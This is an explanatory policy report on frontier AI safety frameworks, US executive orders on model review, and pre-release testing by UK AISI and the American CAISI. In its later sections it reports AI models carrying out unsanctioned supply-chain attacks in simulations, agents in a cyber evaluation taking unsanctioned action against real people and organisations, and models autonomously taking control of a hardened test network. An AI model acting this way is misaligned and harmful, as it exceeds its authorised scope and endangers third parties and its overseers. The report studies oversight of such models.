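Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Mistral may have written one that the public cannot see, because it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which developers of the riskiest models give a framework to the EU's AI Office. The institute did not assess the other four companies without frameworks. The sources for those four are METR's list and Stelling and colleagues, who named the same six companies.

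Some companies published documents by the deadline without fully complying. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 companies had not fully kept the promise. It named Meta, which had published a document; xAI, which had published only a draft; and Mistral, which had published neither.

The Seoul summit cannot explain the first frameworks, because Anthropic and OpenAI both had theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, days before the summit. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered only these three, while its next, in March 2025, covered twelve (METR, 2025).

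The nine additions are much better evidence because these companies published the kind of document a government had asked for, most of them close to the due date. Some, such as Naver, Cohere and G42, were not among the leading developers and had less obvious reason to write a policy on catastrophic risks unprompted. All twelve published frameworks belong to signatories, while Alibaba and DeepSeek have neither signed nor published one, as Stelling and colleagues note.

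That comparison somewhat overstates the summit's effect, since a company willing to publish a framework would also have been more willing to sign. Companies could also copy Anthropic's example without any government asking them to. Still, Seoul probably caused several frameworks to appear, or at least sped them up. The summit mainly spread a practice that a few leading companies already had.

### What the documents contain

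METR compared the twelve frameworks by looking for nine common elements. All twelve companies describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the framework. Eleven describe how they will protect model weights. The other five elements are less common:

- Nine companies set capability thresholds.
- Nine give conditions for halting deployment.
- Eight give conditions for halting development.
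- Nine say when or how often they will evaluate models.
- Seven intend to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, so that a weak test does not make it look safer than it is.

By METR's reading, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia have no capability thresholds. This does not necessarily breach the Seoul promise, because signatories could define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk. Cohere is also the only company with no conditions for halting either deployment or development. Its framework focuses on more familiar harms, including malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs.

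METR recorded whether a framework contained an element, and a single vague sentence could be enough. Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to measure how much each company had committed to. They scored the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (with safeguards, for example), and governing the process.

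Each company received a score between 0% and 100% on each criterion, for 780 scores in all. Two researchers each scored different dimensions, and two others reviewed every score. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

On the external audit criterion, for example, the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 earned 90% for promising yearly outside audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic earned 75% because it promised third-party reviews roughly once a year but limited them to whether it had followed its procedures. OpenAI earned 50% for outside checks of its security controls and safeguards, but not of whether it follows its framework. Google DeepMind earned 10% for saying it might use outside expertise, without committing to an audit.

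The overall scores run from 34% to 8%, with a median of 18%. They fit METR's findings well.

| Company | Overall score, Stelling and colleagues | Elements missing, METR |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | None |
| OpenAI | 33% | None |
| G42 | 24% | None |
| Meta | 21% | None |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | None |
| Microsoft | 18% | None |
| Amazon | 18% | Halting development |
| xAI | 16% | Halting development, drawing out full abilities, evaluation timing |
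| Nvidia | 16% | Capability thresholds, halting deployment, drawing out full abilities, evaluation timing |
| Magic | 11% | Halting deployment, drawing out full abilities |
| Naver | 10% | Capability thresholds, weight security, halting development, drawing out full abilities |
| Cohere | 8% | Capability thresholds, halting deployment, halting development, drawing out full abilities, evaluation timing |

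The six companies with all nine elements also have the highest scores, although Amazon ties with Microsoft. But these six score only 18% to 34%, so a framework can contain every common element and still commit the company to rather little.

The frameworks are weakest on unexpected risks. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%. None of the companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Although the Seoul text refers to independent evaluators, a company could therefore invite them in and still control what they report.

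These scores cover only what companies write down, and companies may do more or less than that. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The focus on text also explains why Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind, although other assessments rate Google DeepMind above Meta. Google DeepMind's framework leaves more to the company's discretion, while Meta's gives more detail on how a model could lead to a catastrophe.

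### Are aviation and nuclear power fair comparisons?

Aviation and nuclear power developed their safety practices over decades, largely by learning from accidents, whereas the oldest AI safety framework dates from September 2023. A score of 34% against a standard from those industries may simply mean the field is young. Stelling and colleagues accept much of this, calling their standard aspirational and saying that low scores may be natural at this stage.

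They defend it partly by arguing that regulators, investors and the public may expect similar assurance from AI companies. They also argue that some AI harms could be irreversible, leaving little chance to learn from accidents. That is a good reason to want mature practices early, but it does not show that anyone yet knows how to carry them out.

Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company had achieved on each criterion to see what was already feasible. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This "peer ceiling" lets readers judge the objection separately for different parts of a framework.

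In governance, the ceiling is 75% and the median 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Appointing a risk committee or having internal auditors check a company's work requires no new science, so the field's youth is a weak excuse for low governance scores. It better explains the scores in risk analysis and evaluation, where the ceiling is only 39% and the median 17%. This part of the standard includes stating how much risk is acceptable, ideally as a probability and severity of harm, and showing that safeguards keep the risk below that level. No company has a well-developed way to do this for a frontier model, so low scores partly reflect the state of the science.

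The ceiling relies on companies outside the five leading developers for the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and ambitious promises may be easy to make for a company whose models are unlikely to trigger them. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that their own organisation, SaferAI, helped to write G42's framework. G42 has the top score for its management risk committee and for external audits, so the researchers are partly measuring other companies against their own organisation's work.

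Even without a comparison to nuclear power, some frameworks fall short of the Seoul commitments, which the companies chose to accept. Under the text's definitions, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify, often relying on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Signatories also promised to explain publicly any changes to their approach, but Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some commitments without clear justification.

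### Paris and New Delhi

By February 2025, when the frameworks were due, the French hosts had turned the meeting into an "AI Action Summit" about innovation and economic opportunity. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion in private investment for AI in France. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, participating organisations presented company safety frameworks away from the summit site, in hastily organised sessions at hotels around Paris. The summit thus gave companies a deadline but little official scrutiny of their frameworks, and The Midas Project's check came from outside government.

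At Seoul, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, later surveyed experts about such thresholds, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recounts. A survey can help governments choose thresholds, but it does not commit them to any. Each company still set its own thresholds in the framework it published.

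The next summit was the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Mistral and Zhipu, which had missed the Paris deadline, still had not published a framework when it ended. By then, large frontier developers covered by SB 53 had a stronger reason to publish one, because the law required it.

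## Executive orders on frontier AI from 2023 to 2026

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to tell the US government how they trained, tested and protected them. Until then, companies had only promised to share such information and had decided for themselves how much. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Sixteen months later he signed Executive Order 14409, under which companies may voluntarily let officials test unreleased models.

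### What Order 14110 required

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", defined in the Federal Register as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The examples include helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model, so Bramble 4 would count if the underlying model could answer questions about pathogens, even if Bramble's filters blocked all of them.

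A developer cannot measure these abilities before it trains a model, so the order used the amount of computation as a provisional test. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would need about 23 days to perform the 2 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Bramble 4.

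Under the order, Bramble would have had to report:

- its plans for training, and the physical and digital security around the training run
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- the model's red-team results, and what the company had done to make it safer

The order based this duty on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. The Act was therefore a better basis for requiring reports than for blocking releases, and the order's reporting section gave the government no power to block them.

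The order defined red-teaming broadly, to include testing for flaws such as discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. The definition mentioned dedicated red teams and collaboration with developers but did not require outside testers, so Bramble could have used only its own staff.

Biden gave the standards agency NIST 270 days to produce red-teaming guidelines, a guide to managing the risks of generative AI, and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing dangerous capabilities. Once the red-teaming guidelines existed, companies would report the results of tests based on them. Until then, they had to report any red-teaming they had done in four areas: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The White House pledge of July 2023 covered all four areas and also societal risks such as discrimination.

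The order therefore turned part of a voluntary promise into a legal duty, though a narrow one. Under the interim wording, a company that had run no tests in these areas had no results to report. Companies sent their reports to the government, so the order did not require them to add anything to their system cards.

### What existed when Trump revoked it

By January 2025, NIST had produced most of its guidance, but the Commerce Department had not finished its permanent reporting rule. NIST published its guide to generative AI in July 2024, along with advice on secure software development and a first draft of guidance on managing the misuse of dual-use models. The misuse guidance was still a draft when the order was revoked, days after NIST issued a second version.

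The Biden administration announced in January 2024 that it had begun using the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety test results. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required reports every quarter. The department had not issued a final rule when Trump took office.

The computing threshold probably covered very few finished models during the order's 15 months, since CSIS counted only three above 10²⁶ operations as late as May 2026. But companies also had to report planned training runs, and the reports were not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the government learned.

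Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. In July 2025, the administration promised in its AI Action Plan to remove "red tape and onerous regulation".

### Claude Mythos Preview and the drafts of Order 14409

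In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access through a programme called Project Glasswing.

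The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) explains that only a few companies, which had agreed to restrictions, could use the most capable systems at the time. This gave defenders a head start that might not last, because other developers would eventually build similar systems and some would not restrict them. Seeing new models early would give the government time to prepare.

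Order 14409 does not mention Mythos, but its contents are consistent with Mythos having prompted it. The review covers only cyber abilities, and a separate part of the order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The order also envisages early access for "trusted partners", similar to what Anthropic had already arranged through Glasswing. Government policy and company practice seem to have influenced each other here, with Anthropic's release plan serving as a rough model for government policy.

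Officials considered stronger versions. Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. By May, the draft made the review voluntary and allowed the government up to 90 days' access. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Trump called off a planned signing on 21 May, reportedly because the draft might hold American companies back against Chinese competitors. The version he signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days, much closer to the industry's figure than to the original one. It also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

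### How the review works

Section 3 of the order, in the text from the White House, sets out a process with five main steps:

1. **Submission.** A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies for review.
2. **Benchmarking.** Officials assess the model's advanced cyber abilities through a classified process. They share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
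3. **Designation.** The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The director first consults other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.
4. **Government access.** The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property protect the developer.
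5. **Choice of partners.** The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that will receive early access, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be earlier than the public launch. Suppose Bramble wants to give Bramble 5 to a group of banks and utilities on 15 August and to the public on 1 September. The government could have the model from 16 July, 47 days before the public launch. Under the May draft, the government's access could have begun on 17 May.

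Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define "trusted partner", limit how long the partners' early access lasts, or specify when the public gets the model. In principle, a developer and the government could agree to keep a model among trusted partners indefinitely.

Section 3 also bars officials from reading anything in it as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This limit does not take away powers they have under other laws, including export controls.

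| | Order 14110 (October 2023) | Order 14409 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | To report to the Commerce Department | None |
| Statute behind the duty or review | Defense Production Act | None named |
| Models covered | Provisionally, those above 10²⁶ training operations | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability |
| Main risks | Biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
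| What the government receives | Plans, security measures and test results | Access to the model |
| Who tests the model | The developer, with or without outsiders | The government, in addition to the developer |

A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would meet Biden's definition and not Trump's. The Congressional Research Service describes this change as part of a shift from AI safety towards security. But testers with access to a model can find things its developer missed or did not report.

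### Two restrictions before the review was ready

The agencies had 60 days to design the process. Before they finished, the administration restricted the release of models from two companies.

The Commerce Department's export control directive to Anthropic on 12 June applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. To make sure it complied, Anthropic turned off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that the government eased the restrictions around the start of July.

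Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that Sol, the strongest version, did not cross the "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities in the company's safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI still gave uncertainty about misuse as one reason for a phased release. In discussing the request, OpenAI also said that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term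 default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more direct about the cause, writing that the limited preview replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". This is unusually good evidence of government influence because the company stated what it would otherwise have done. Altman had some incentive to blame the government for an unpopular delay, but the White House did not deny making the request.

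After further government testing, OpenAI scheduled the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official disputed the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

### A framework that the public cannot read

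The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that those three companies and Meta had not seen the details of the final version before a briefing on 4 August.

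Order 14409 classifies the benchmarking process, but it does not classify the framework or require anyone to publish it. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details. A developer that was not at the briefing would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

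On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework or indicated when it might. Neither the government nor a company has to release the results of a review or reveal that one took place. OpenAI's submission of its Astra model is publicly known only because Altman mentioned it, calling the process "productive".

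The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. This matters for external evaluation because UK AISI also depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, since detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers. It has less reason to keep secret the rules on who may take part and how officials protect a company's information. Tech Policy Press suggests that the government keep its red-teaming benchmarks classified but publish a simpler test, based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers know whether the review applies to them.

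Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the models and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Adding another assessor would take time, which could be a problem in a 30-day window.

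### How voluntary is the review?

Critics from both sides of American politics argue that the review amounts to a licensing system. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the day OpenAI began its limited preview, says the order creates an involuntary preapproval system and that nobody, including the administration, seems to know what a company has to do to pass. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

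The argument depends on what a company might expect if it refused the review. Skipping the review could save Bramble up to 30 days, but the Commerce Department might then issue a directive like the one Anthropic received, and Bramble could lose its customers for weeks. Even a small chance of that could make the review seem worth the delay, even if no official made a threat.

Order 14409 does not specify what happens to a developer that declines to take part, as Arnold & Porter notes, and agencies could create incentives to participate or later write the same standards into government contracts. Anthropic had been in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk. Cato Institute analyst Juan Londoño warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

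However, the June directive to Anthropic was not a response to the company refusing this review, because the framework did not yet exist. The episode shows that the government can take a model off the market quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that officials would do so to punish a company for not participating.

On the opposing side, Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the order's text makes 30 days a maximum, not a waiting period. A company may launch a model before officials finish testing it, and their tests can run alongside the company's own. A compulsory system would also need statutory authority, and Just Security expects that courts would quickly block one without it.

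The review may not be new for the leading developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had all agreed to government testing before Trump signed the order, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. OpenAI might therefore have submitted Astra even without the order.

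Companies may also want such a review. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for mandatory government testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI was concerned about safety but also had a commercial interest, because large, well-funded companies can bear the cost of testing more easily than their rivals.

The delay to GPT-5.6 supports the critics' claim that a voluntary request can change a release. But the delay came from a direct request, made two weeks after the Anthropic directive and more than a month before the framework was complete. It should therefore count as an effect of the administration's wider power over developers rather than of the review that Order 14409 created. Biden's order placed a legal duty on companies but gave the government no comparable way to delay a launch.

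In the autumn the administration also turned to company self-policing through the September accord, whose signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord does not settle whether a company can decline a government review without reprisal. The best evidence that it can would be a developer that refused a review of a powerful model, launched it anyway and was not punished. The public might never learn of such a case, because neither side has to disclose who takes part.

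## Government testing institutes and access to unreleased models

Governments were testing unreleased AI models by agreement with developers well before Order 14409 set up its review. UK AISI had begun by February 2024, and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August. Neither institute can require a company to provide a model, so both need developers' permission to test products the developers want to sell.

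### From access to report

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes a method that was still partly a pilot. The institute chose models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using training compute as a rough guide, and acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems.

Suppose UK AISI chooses to test Bramble 4. The version Bramble sells will refuse many dangerous requests, so testing only that version could hide what the model can do. UK AISI therefore asks for a second version without refusal training, the ability to switch other safeguards on and off, and permission to fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks). It also wants regular talks with Bramble's technical staff and the results of Bramble's own tests. Bramble may not get to see the test questions. UK AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its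 tests, presumably because a company that knew the questions could prepare its next model for them.

The testers assess whether the model could help people make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They also assess whether it can act on its own in ways that limit human oversight, whether it can manipulate people, and how robust its safeguards are. Automated tests are quick and broad but don't resemble real use. If they produce a worrying or surprising result, the institute moves to more intensive testing.

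| Level | What the testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report |
| Standard | Tailored prompting, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people | Several weeks |

Bramble gave outsiders two weeks of access to Bramble 4. If the automated tests found a problem on day 4, a standard investigation would end between day 11 and day 18, possibly after the launch, and an elevated one would almost certainly end after it. To save time, UK AISI designs its experiments and drafts its report before it receives the model. It was also considering doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one.

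The institute aims to report to the developer before release, so the developer has a chance to fix a weak safeguard. Bramble would still decide whether to launch, because the institute does not pass or fail models. In 2024 it considered the science too young for an outside evaluator to certify a system as safe. Institute staff use code names for the company and the exercise, and only people who need the information can see it. These steps do not guarantee that the public learns the result.

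### The American agreements of 2024 and 2026

The August 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency, but some results still became public. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment, and UK AISI lists posts on both tests, dated November and December 2024. The American institute's main role stayed much the same after it was renamed in June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

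On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre can evaluate models before release and assess them afterwards, and developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. Microsoft announced a separate partnership with UK AISI on the same day.

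By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. This is good evidence that developers were granting access regularly, but NIST did not name the models or give any results, and the total may combine tests from before and after release. The nearest British figure counts systems instead of evaluations. By December 2025 UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, and one system can go through several evaluations.

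### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*, which reports a test directly relevant to one company's safety framework. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks and defence. UK AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak route planted for models to find, whereas Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route.

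The range took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence body, reviewed the design. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The institute gave three OpenAI models the goal of gaining administrative control over the research part of the network, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results:

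| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one further run. The results are a large change from April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range with weak defences. UK AISI reported at the time that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

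UK AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities in its Preparedness Framework. The strength of that support depends on how OpenAI defines Critical. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

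Zero Energy fits the broad-goal part of the definition well. The models received an objective and no instructions, and they developed and tested ideas of their own in a way that UK AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. However, the test differed from a real attack in several ways, most of which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes:

- The models ran without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
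- The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to attacks.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than UK AISI intended, though they had no login credentials.
- One built-in security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates.
- The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, which most organisations rely on.

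The setup error matters most for the Critical rating, because a model that starts partly inside a network has not carried out the whole attack. UK AISI plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network in the next version. The lack of defenders matters more for judging the danger to real companies. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

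Other limits mean the results may understate what the models can do. UK AISI regards the results as a minimum because a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve them. It also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Zero Energy is weaker evidence about whether the models can attack many real-world systems. Irregular, a private evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but none of the "Elite" ones. Under OpenAI's definition, though, a model needs to meet only one of the two descriptions.

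OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical when it released the model on 3 September, three months before the British result became public. The test therefore looks much more like confirmation of the rating than a cause of it. But it gives outsiders evidence about a rating that OpenAI otherwise assigns to its own product and that triggers safeguards even before release.

This check was also fairly comfortable for OpenAI, because it had chosen the more cautious rating and the institute agreed. Suppose instead that Bramble had rated Bramble 4 below its critical threshold, and the model had then solved Zero Energy in every run. Bramble would have had to explain why its threshold did not cover such a model, or raise the rating and add safeguards. UK AISI could not have forced Bramble to do either, but it could have published the result, which customers and regulators could have compared with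 Bramble's framework.

Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price would cost only about $2,000. Building the range took five months and was probably the expensive part, and the two Astra models solved it the first time UK AISI tested them. A government institute that wants its tests to stay informative has to keep paying skilled people to build harder ones.

### What a system card reveals about government tests

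Published government tests can give a different picture of a model than its developer's system card does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

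On 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI published the card, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. Astra did this in 29.2% of the simulations, none of which touched real systems (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

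Both results can be right, since OpenAI and UK AISI tested the model in different situations. OpenAI also acknowledged in a revision of the card that observing no failures does not prove that a model is reliable everywhere. But someone who read only the card's summary would probably have expected the opposite of what UK AISI found.

Part of the problem is that government testers may still be working or writing up their findings on launch day. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, but published the Zero Energy results about two weeks after the launch. A developer could add a government finding to its card after publication. OpenAI amended the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in September to clarify its evaluations, correct figures and add other products.

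A model card that mentions a government test may still leave out what readers need to interpret it. Suppose a developer writes in its card that UK AISI tested its model before launch and shared its findings. That would be true whether the institute ran automated questions for three days or had experts attack the model for a month. Readers would also need to know whether the safeguards were on, whether the testers had the final version or an earlier one, and whether the developer changed anything afterwards.

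Some government tests cannot appear in a system card. The American centre has evaluated unreleased models, and a model that is never released will normally have no card. The centre also does classified work, which a developer may be unable to describe. A government test that is missing from a card may therefore still have taken place. A mention of a test doesn't imply approval either, since UK AISI's view is that its evaluations don't certify safety.

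### What each institute publishes

An institute that relies on voluntary access has a reason to avoid embarrassing developers, since a company could refuse to provide its next model. UK AISI published its unfavourable supply-chain finding in September 2026, and six weeks later OpenAI still gave it a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off. This shows that an institute can publish bad news about a leading company and keep working with it, but one case does not prove that access is secure, especially when the developer is under public pressure to look cooperative.

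UK AISI has also been open about its own failures. It published an incident report after AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. In OpenAI's account of what appears to be the same episode, UK AISI told the company on 3 August that models had gone beyond the scope of a test that began on 25 July. Two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. In October, UK AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned attack in the incident, and an update on how the institute had tightened its security.

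The American centre published much less in the same period. It was still issuing joint work with UK AISI on 23 July, when NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American closed models. American developers had no reason to object to that finding, so its publication is little evidence of whether the centre would have published one they disliked. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre's public reports had suddenly stopped, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

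By November the centre had other problems too. It had lost staff, and it receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the centre's acting director. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

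Funding probably explains some of the difference between the two institutes, particularly in how many difficult tests each can build. It doesn't explain why the American centre stopped publishing reports, because its budget was just as small when it was publishing them, and a short summary of a finished evaluation costs little to publish.

### Closeness to the White House

Officials recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Critics worry that the White House could politicise the centre's work, or that someone could alter or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

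The argument for influence has some logic, because the centre cannot stop a release, whereas the White House got OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 in June by asking. A worrying test result could therefore have more effect if it went directly to a presidential adviser than if it only appeared in a technical report. Officials might also act faster on a finding from staff they speak to every week.

There was little sign of such a benefit by early November. The centre still had a small budget and no permanent head, and under Order 14409 the director of the NSA decides which models qualify for review. The reporting arrangement was new, however, and may have had too little time to produce results. The centre could also have influence that is not publicly visible, for example if a private warning from it led officials to call a developer.

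The concern about independence also needs qualifying. The public reports had stopped by August, apparently before the new arrangement began, so the arrangement is unlikely to have caused the halt. The centre was also always open to political direction, since it belongs to the Commerce Department and had already renegotiated its agreements to match the Commerce Secretary's directives.

UK AISI is also part of government, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but it still publishes findings that companies would rather not see. More importantly, outsiders can compare its published results with what ministers and developers do next. If the White House persuaded the American centre to soften a conclusion, outsiders would have no published report in which to notice the change.

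Being close to the White House and publishing nothing is therefore worse than either alone. A centre that reported to the White House but also published its methods and main results would have some protection, because outsiders could see a sudden change in its conclusions. Even if some details have to stay secret, a government can still publish success rates, costs and a long list of caveats, as UK AISI did in its December report.

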